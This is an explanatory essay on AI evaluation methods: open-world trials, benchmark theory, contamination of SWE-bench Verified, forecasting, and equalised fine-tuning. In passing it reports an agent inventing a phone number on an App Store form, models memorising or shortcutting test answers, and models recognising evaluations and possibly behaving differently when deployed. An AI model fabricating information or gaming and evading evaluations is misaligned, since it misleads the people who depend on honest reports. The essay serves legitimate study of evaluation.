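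They propose that evaluators publish a card with every result to explain what a higher score is supposed to mean, which skills the tasks require and which conditions the evaluators varied or held fixed. Where possible, evaluators would also report on the card whether the conclusion holds under a different theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a similar procedure. Researchers would state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions it depends on, look for evidence for and against each condition, and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

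Many engineers would find this excessive. They want a number that is quick to compute and goes up when the model gets better, and they don't much mind what it measures. Jo and Wilson accept that use, but point out that other people then quote the same numbers as evidence of ability. Jo and Wilson's own results suggest that the theory matters most for finding out what a model is bad at. It matters less for choosing the best model, because averages and item response theory generally ranked the seven models in the same order.

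### Giving models real work

A better theory still leaves the model answering test questions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, describe a range of methods that runs from short questions to real tasks:

1. single questions with short answers, such as GPQA-Diamond
2. open-ended conversation
3. agent benchmarks that grade only the outcome, such as SWE-bench
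4. agent benchmarks in which evaluators also read the logs, the step-by-step records of what the agent did
5. open-world evaluations, in which an agent takes on a long and messy task, usually in a real setting

An open-world evaluation typically involves one task or a handful. People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being studied, and the evaluators read the logs closely instead of relying on an average score. In one example, Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run. In another, Claude managed a small office shop with real customers and money.

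Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate ability because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for. Tidy test environments also leave out the vague instructions and surprises of real work. Some behaviors that raise scores are harmful elsewhere. For example, a model that always guesses will do better on multiple-choice medical questions, but doctors wouldn't want guesses presented as advice.

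Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent may fail a task it could otherwise do because a website requires it to prove it is human, or because a button doesn't respond as expected. A person could step in to clear the obstacle in one run, but not in hundreds. Few evaluators could afford to repeat a task like the compiler, which cost about $20,000, often enough to calculate an average.

This is also why Kapoor and colleagues accept very small samples. Estimating how well an agent usually does takes many runs, but one success may be enough to show that it can do a task at all, given enough time, money and help. They want institutions to have some warning, because what an agent can do today only at great expense may soon be cheap and common.

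### An app and two research papers

In their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They were more interested in the other steps publishing requires than in the programming. These include security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review.

The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. Apple's rules, the evaluators' own approval step and a software crash caused four of these interventions, and the agent caused the other by losing track of login details the evaluators had given it. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

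The logs contain details that a pass mark would have left out. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up. It also found, unprompted, a cheaper way to check for replies, which cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. The evaluators told Apple about the trial four weeks before they published it, because spammers might soon use agents to submit apps in bulk.

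A second trial produced a very different result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agents wrote.

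The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. They spent less than half of their model budgets, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and saw nearly all the same failures.

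Other evaluators had already seen agents beat human experts on narrower tasks, where the aim is to improve a fixed number. Someone who looked only at those results might have expected more from the agents than they delivered. But some predictions were too pessimistic. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about technical errors beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on ones they couldn't resolve, and this didn't happen. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the rejections may not hold for long.

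### What the alternatives cost

Very small samples leave an agent's success rate uncertain. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first attempt, so the published app shows that the task is possible but little about how often an agent would complete it. The two rejections are also inconclusive, because they are compatible at the 95% level with a success rate as high as 78%. Kirgis and colleagues rely more on the logs, where the same mistakes recur, but two papers are a narrow sample of AI research.

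Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method can't rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Trials also can't be repeated exactly, because the internet changes and a later agent may find an account of the first attempt. Outsiders can still check the analysis if the logs are published.

Human help makes the results harder to interpret, and its effect depends on whether the agent succeeded. In the App Store trial, the evaluators had to decide whether a crash was the agent's fault or bad luck, and a stricter judge might give the agent less credit. In the research trial, people gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. The papers failed even with this help, which makes the negative result more convincing.

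Another weakness is that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Blind review would remove that bias, but its decisions can be inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

Evaluators still need to define what a test measures when its tasks are realistic. The compiler built by Claude agents could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from a standard compiler with its optimisations switched off. Some people admired it as months of expert work done in days, but others criticised it as a poor compiler. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether their agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had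 become fixed on their early ideas. Kapoor and colleagues now advise evaluators to state what they are measuring before they start, much as the measurement scientists do.

Parts of the measurement scientists' programme are slow. Eriksson and colleagues cite research on benchmarks that take weeks or months to run, during which developers may release new models. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on powerful AI chips, or some six weeks on a single one, to compare their 56 benchmarks. They have published the results, so the designer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings without much computing. Other improvements are even easier. A designer can write a clear definition in an afternoon and add error bars with a few lines of code. Collecting tasks that represent real work and paying experts to judge the answers is much more expensive, and Bean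 and colleagues accept that designers will have to trade completeness against cost.

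## The case for imperfect but useful tests

Defenders of evaluation can accept most of these criticisms. David Manheim, who has helped lead an effort to agree on good evaluation practice, adds more in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*. Evaluators often compare a model with a "human level" score that Manheim says is hard to interpret. The people behind that score may have been experts or undergraduates, they may not have had enough time, and unlike models, they get tired. Manheim still argues that people should use the results, adapting the statistician George Box's line to say that all model evaluations are wrong, but some are useful.

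### Trusting results and ignoring them

Manheim thinks that trusting evaluations and ignoring them are both obvious errors. Two groups ignore them. One wrongly predicted that AI would not match people at some task, and still looks for reasons to dismiss what models can do. The other predicted that superhuman AI would exist by now and insists that today's models prove it right. Test results count against both groups' claims, even though the tests are flawed.

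Governments have to make decisions about AI whether or not the tests are good. Manheim argues that without test results, they rely on general impressions or on a default, such as leaving the industry to regulate itself. A flawed test is useful if it guides those decisions better than impressions or a default would.

Manheim also quotes a saying that the first data point is the most valuable. Miller's error bars show why this is often true. Before any test, a model's success rate on some kind of task could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If it then gets five of ten questions right, the 95% interval runs from roughly 19% to 81%. Ten more questions with the same success rate narrow the interval only to about 28% to 72%. The first ten questions removed more uncertainty than the next ten, although a ten-question test is still a poor one.

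Manheim sets three conditions for a useful result. Suppose a developer announces that its model solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks. First, readers need to know what the developer did, including the model version, the tools and the outputs. Second, they need context, such as how the previous model scored, what an attacker could do with this level of skill, and whether the tasks are a valid measure of hacking. Third, the result must be able to change a decision. If the developer would release the model in the same way whether it scored 10% or 90%, the test doesn't help with that decision, however well it was designed.

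Manheim calls the current state of both information and context "a mess". The third condition is slowly improving, because companies have adopted safety policies and governments have begun to set requirements. The problems with information and context weaken the defence somewhat, because many published results don't yet meet the conditions for being useful. Manheim replies that most of the remedies are already agreed in principle and that checklists for better reporting exist. Some conflicts will remain. For example, an auditor may have to keep test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents the public from inspecting them.

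### How benchmarks broke the rules and still worked

The history of machine learning offers a different defence of imperfect tests. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025) lists the standard complaints that benchmarks narrow the aims of research, encourage gaming, and reward models that exploit quirks in the data. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts all of these complaints and asks why benchmarks still drove so much progress.

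Benchmarks have influenced AI research and funding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that in a 1987 test of speech recognition, the most advanced AI programs could not beat simple statistical methods. The result contributed to a long loss of interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, and money and researchers returned to the field.

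By the rules of statistics, these tests should have become useless. A score is an unbiased estimate only if the test data had no influence on the model, so model builders should keep the data private and use it once. Instead, they put test sets on the internet and adjusted their models against them for years. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes.

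Even when nobody games the test, picking the best score favours lucky models. If 1,000 models, each with a true accuracy of 75%, took a test of 50,000 pictures and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 0.6 percentage points too high. Builders who adjust a model after every score can inflate the result much further.

Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. During a competition, entrants can check their progress against a public ranking as often as the rules allow. The organisers then decide the final ranking with separate data that they use only once. If entrants had mostly fitted their models to the public test data, their scores should have fallen sharply on the final data. They found little evidence of such a drop.

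In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues ran a similar check on ImageNet itself. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, collecting pictures from the same website and a similar period and paying online workers to check the labels. They then ran existing models on 10,000 new pictures.

| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Original rank | New rank |
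|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. Chance could not explain it, because the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is only about one point. Nor could years of tuning on the old test, because newer models had more opportunity for that and should have lost more. In fact they lost slightly less. Across all the models, the relationship was roughly

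new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both in percentage points, so each point gained on the old pictures was worth about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool, the models got almost exactly their old scores.

ImageNet's absolute scores therefore depended on small details of how people had chosen the pictures, but the ranking of models hardly did. The ranking also stays largely the same whether graders accept one guess, five guesses or several correct labels, even though about 20% of the pictures have more than one plausible label, according to an estimate cited by Freiesleben and Zezulka.

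### A dataset built to be different

The new pictures still came from the same website and showed the same kinds of things. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether researchers would have favoured the same designs if the field had spent those years on a completely different dataset. They built one that, like ImageNet, has 1,000 classes with 1,000 examples of each, but differs in most other ways. ImageNet has 147 categories of dog, while ImageNot's classes are arbitrary and exclude everything in ImageNet. Software chose each picture because its web caption resembled the definition of the class, and nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong.

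Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known model designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, from scratch on ImageNot. They gave every design the same number of tuning runs, set in advance, because someone who knows the expected ranking could otherwise keep adjusting a model until it matched.

The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Their accuracy was lower on ImageNot, ranging from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But the best design scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both datasets, and the relative gains of the others matched almost as closely (a correlation of 0.99).

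Nine landmark designs are a fairly easy test of a ranking, because most of them differ by a wide margin. Salaudeen and Hardt note that designs with very similar scores can be hard to rank, and on CIFAR-10 the error bars of many of the best designs overlapped. They also warn against extending the result, which concerns benchmarks used to find better designs, to benchmarks used to measure a model's capabilities.

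Even for that purpose, the ranking has limits. In Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, the researchers tried 19 ImageNet models on six sets of pictures that experts had collected for a practical purpose, such as recognising diseased cassava leaves or wild animals. They trained each model further on each task and tuned it extensively. Among models with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a gain of ten points there went with the following average gains on a 100-point scale:

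| Task | Gain for every ten points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in cells | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap pictures | 1.1 |
| Detecting skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading eye disease in diabetics | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellite pictures | 0.0 |

A task might show no gains because models already do it as well as anyone can. Fang and colleagues checked for this with the eye scans, where the winner of a public competition had scored 0.936 out of a maximum of 1. Their own models improved when they added training data and used larger, more varied pictures, but a newer design by itself made little difference. With the data and picture changes, an older design scored 0.896 and a deeper version of it scored 0.890.

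The two studies are compatible. ImageNot differs from ImageNet in many ways, but both consist of pictures from the web, and Fang and colleagues suspect that ImageNet scores predict performance best on such pictures. A researcher in 2015 could reasonably have used ImageNet to choose which design to develop further. A hospital choosing software for eye scans would have learned little from the same ranking and done better to test the candidates on its own scans. Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as stable as those of image models, partly because developers train language models on different and largely unknown material.

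### What a flawed test is worth

A developer deciding whether one new model needs safeguards has to ask how much a flawed test would improve the decision, because a ranking can't answer that question. This improvement, called the value of information, is the expected loss from deciding without the test minus the expected loss from deciding with it.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. Releasing it without safeguards costs $100 million if it has the ability and nothing if it doesn't. Safeguards cost $10 million and fully prevent the loss. Without a test, releasing the model unguarded has an expected cost of 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million, so the developer should add safeguards.

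Now suppose a test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. The developer adds safeguards only if the test finds the ability. Out of 100 such models, 20 would have the ability, and the test would catch 16 of them. It would also give a false alarm for 8 of the other 80. The developer would pay for safeguards on 24 models (240) and suffer the loss on the four that the test missed (400), for a total of 640, or 6.4 per model. That is 3.6 less than the cost of 10 per model without the test, so the developer should run the test if it costs less than 3.6 per model.

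A perfect test would reduce the cost to 2, because the developer would pay for safeguards only on the 20 dangerous models. The flawed test provides a little under half of that saving, even though it misses a fifth of the dangerous models and a third of its alarms are false.

The calculation assumes the developer knows how often the test catches the ability. Suppose the test catches it only 30% of the time, perhaps because the evaluators put too little effort into elicitation, but the developer acts as if the rate were 80%. The test would then catch 6 of the 20 dangerous models and miss 14. The loss would rise to 15.4 per model, which is worse than having no test.

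| Policy | Models with safeguards, out of 100 | Dangerous models released unguarded | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard every model | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Safeguard none | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Follow a test that catches 80% | 24 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Follow a test that catches 60% | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Follow a test that catches 30% | 14 | 14 | 15.4 |

If s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, the average loss from following it is 20.8 − 18s. At s = 60% this equals 10, the average loss without the test, so following a test that catches a smaller share does harm. Critics of evaluation can fairly say that developers rarely know what share their tests catch, and Kaur notes that they almost never report it.

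But the harm comes from the developer's mistake about the test. A developer who knew that the test caught only 30% of dangerous models would work out that 14 of the 86 models it cleared, or 16%, were dangerous. Safeguards are worth their cost whenever the chance of danger is above 10%, so this developer would add them whatever the result, at a cost of 10, the same as without the test. Someone who knows how bad a test is therefore loses nothing by using it except the price of running it.

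A developer who is unsure of the catch rate can average the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. If 80% and 30% seem equally likely, the average is 55%, which is below the break-even point, so the developer should ignore a clean result. A clean result becomes worth acting on once the developer is at least 60% confident that the rate is 80%. Because the decision depends on the catch rate, research into how well a test works can be as valuable as the test itself.

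The example also illustrates Manheim's third condition. If the developer had initially put the chance of danger at 50%, a clean result from the better test would lower it only to 18%, and the developer would still add safeguards. If the initial estimate had been 1%, an alarm would raise it only to 7.5%, and the developer would still release the model without safeguards. The result can change the decision only if the initial estimate is between about 1.4% and 33%.

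The saying about the first data point holds for the better test but not for the worse one. Adding a second, independent test that also catches 80% lowers the cost from 6.4 to 4.2, a saving of 2.2 compared with 3.6 for the first. With tests that catch only 30%, the developer would need four clean results before the chance of danger fell below 10%, so the first three would not change the decision on their own. If all four tests shared a flaw, such as the same poor harness, they would tend to miss the same models, and four clean results would be much weaker evidence of safety.

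### What forecasters missed

The starting figure in such a calculation is a judgement, and recent judgements about AI have often been poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take between six and 18.

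The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

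Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment yet.

An older set of forecasts has the same bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters gave, on average, a 9.7% chance to the progress AI later made on four tests, and experts gave it 24.6%. One of the tests was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI achieved gold-medal performance in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance.

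Other forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over software development and then far surpassing humans within 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the events set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for other changes in the pace. They could make this correction because they had predicted numbers that could be checked against later measurements.

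### How far tests would have corrected them

People who base their forecasts on test scores can do well, at least when predicting other test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people, given recent figures to start from, forecast results for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard maths problems) | 40% | 41% |
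| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner. This suggests that the forecasts were accurate because of the data, not because the group expected unusually fast AI progress. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low, and many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning had relied on how hard the test looked instead of extending the existing trend.

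Forecasters did worse on questions outside the benchmarks. They predicted about half the revenue that the companies reached, and they gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical and biological risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that models could give much help to people without expert training. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on these questions.

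Test scores also need context to be interpreted correctly. Todd had FrontierMath results and still guessed far too low, and gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd assumed that it would partly return to the older, slower trend. Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that rises from 2% to 4% will later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, so a forecaster who expects it to go from 10% to 12% will guess far too low. Todd's forecasts improved after correcting both mistakes with the help of the same kind of data. Manheim finds this context missing from most published results.

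The mathematics forecast missed for another reason. Todd suspected that solving problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, might be a long way from having new ideas. Measurement scientists recommend this kind of caution about what a score shows, but it contributed to a forecast of only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. Doubts about a test are a reason to be less certain in both directions, but people can easily treat them as a reason to expect less of AI.

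Even a sound test may not correct a very confident forecaster. In the release example, a developer who put the danger at 1% would have raised that estimate to only 7.5% after an alarm from the better test, and would still have released the model without safeguards. A second alarm, from an independent test, would have raised the estimate to 39%, well above the level at which safeguards are justified.

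## Whether a high score shows ability or preparation for the test

Forecasters predicted several benchmark scores for the end of 2025 quite accurately by extending past trends. But scores can rise steadily without models getting much better at the abilities the benchmarks are named after.

Suppose a new model scores 75% on a programming test where its predecessor scored 60%. The new model may be better at programming. Its training data may also have included some of the answers, or it may have been trained more on similar tasks. Some tasks may have faulty graders that a model can satisfy only if it was trained on the expected answer. Or the model may have found a shortcut that passes tasks without solving them. Evaluators need a different check for each explanation.

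### Memorised answers

The most direct check for contamination is to compare the training data with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates, and tasks with the same meaning in different words. Searching only for identical passages isn't enough because it misses paraphrased questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in a summary of earlier research.

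Usually only the developer can check how much a test overlaps with a model's training data. In *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Andy Zhang, Klyman, Mai and colleagues (2025) found that most models have no public figures on this overlap, and that outsiders can't measure it without access to the training data.

Outsiders therefore look for signs of memorization in a model's output. They can hide a part of a test question that shouldn't be possible to work out from the rest, such as one of the answer options, and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports results from this test for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three filled in the hidden part correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still got some of the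 new ones right, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has seen the question.

Evaluators can also change details that shouldn't matter. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), researchers replaced all the names and categories in a logic test, turning "animal" into "angel", for example. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no worse on the new version, and in one setting its score rose from 89.7% to 99.3%. The score of the much smaller Falcon3 10B fell significantly, as one would expect if it had partly relied on memory.

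An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of how much memorised answers can be worth. Researchers trained copies of one small model on different data and tested them on six benchmarks:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples, plus the six benchmarks three times over | 53.3% |
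| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% |

Contamination raised the average score by nearly 11 points, while extensive training without contamination raised it by nearly 19. Someone who saw only the averages could easily mistake the contaminated model for one that had moderately improved.

Contamination also affects base models, which developers and researchers train further for particular uses. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, checked 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for those items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. This correction may be too harsh, because a model that has memorised an answer might also have been able to work it out.

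### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software bugs, is an unusually well-documented case because OpenAI, which created it in 2024, publicly abandoned it less than two years later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the test works and what went wrong.

Each task comes from a bug report in one of 12 public Python projects whose programmers have since fixed the bug. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to fix the bug without seeing the tests used to grade its change. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

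The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many faulty tasks. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

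| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand details that a correct fix doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check for features that the report doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the model has to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the report, so a model that fixes the bug but gives its function a different name will fail. In another task, the report describes only one problem, but the tests cover three, because the original programmers fixed all three at once.

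The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best model scored within three points of that. Faulty tasks had therefore been lowering scores, and progress may have been slow partly because scores could not rise much further.

A model can pass some faulty tasks if it has memorized what the original programmers wrote. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them depended on a setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this setting was introduced around version 4.1 of the software, which matches the release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the six-month rise in the best score, but OpenAI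 doesn't show that the model solved all of them from memory.

OpenAI then checked how widespread the problem was. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the report, the original fix and the tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to draw details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. An AI judge rated how much task-specific knowledge each reply contained, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models had memorized details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix exactly from a fragment of the report, Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a report and its fix from the task's identifier.

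OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting the scores and asked other developers to do the same. There is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI published examples of contaminated tasks rather than a count, so the effect on scores remains unclear.

*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates this effect by comparing the share of tasks that models solved with and without the contaminated tasks included. The difference shrank from 42.5% for models from 2023 to 5.2% for those from 2025. For tasks that take a person 15 to 60 minutes, it shrank from 55.8% to almost nothing. Models with higher reported scores also lost less, and *BenchChecker* concludes that the benchmark still reflects real progress. The correction covers only contamination that the researchers could detect, and a model that solves nearly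 every task will lose little whichever tasks they remove.

Both findings can be true. A benchmark may correctly show that models from 2025 are far better than those from 2023 and still be useless for choosing between two models that score 79% and 81%. Epoch AI still runs the test, but only on the 484 tasks it could validate on its own systems, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the test "Flawed". *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) lists one task on which even the original programmers' fix fails.

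For now, OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks. The same probing found some contamination there, but it was rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI also wants more tests that experts write in private and grade by hand, though these cost more.

Graders can also be too lenient. Evaluators can catch shortcuts by reading the logs and having people inspect work that passed. *BAITBENCH* plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and measures how often agents take them. In some tests, models have found an answer key or recognised that they were being evaluated. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) cautions that a model that acts on such recognition may behave differently in real use.

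### Practice on similar tasks

A model may have been prepared for a test even if it has never seen the test's questions. Developers add questions and answers to the training data, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes software that ranks documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions and keeps roughly the top tenth.

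In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) don't consider it cheating to train a model on the task a test uses. This training can make the model better at the task, but it becomes a problem when people compare models that have had different amounts of it.

Researchers compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and the rest later. When trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Developers seemed to have found much better ways to train models.

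The researchers then gave every model the same extra training (fine-tuning). For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths examples. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. Newer models trained with more computing power still did better, but most of the newer models' apparent advantage at equal computing power had disappeared.

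To check this explanation, the researchers tried to create such a lead themselves. They fine-tuned copies of some older models on the practice material, and the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned both groups further on practice material, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test.

Another experiment suggests that memorised answers were not the main cause of newer models' lead on MMLU. On ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually check which of four answers a model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead when tested this way. When the researchers listed the options in the question and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The questions and answers were the same in both versions, so the newer models had probably become better at the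 multiple-choice format.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the same correction on a larger scale, with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on the practice questions for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on questions it had not practised on.

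Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, compares ordinary testing to an exam for which some students happen to have studied the right material. When all models get the same preparation, the test shows which one learns the task best.

The researchers measured how well two benchmarks agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in reverse. If there are no ties, the benchmarks agree on which model is better in (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs of models. On average, τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, or from agreement on about 76% of model pairs to 88%. It rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

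| Benchmarks compared | τ without preparation | τ with equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All 24, on average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and each of the others, on average | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Before the correction, the two maths tests agreed with each other only slightly more than tests of unrelated subjects did. Someone choosing a model for mathematics could have reached quite different conclusions depending on which test they looked at.

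The method takes extra computing power, many benchmarks have no practice questions, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models easily. The study also tested only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and used mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. The method's main drawback is that it measures how good a model could become with training. A company that wants to use a model as it is should look at the ordinary score, while one that plans to train it on its own documents may learn more from the corrected score.

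The choice of practice material also affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on four different datasets, and its accuracy on a maths test varied by more than 16 points. They propose a method that needs no separate dataset. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer. It then attempts each test question many times, and training rewards its most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is right.

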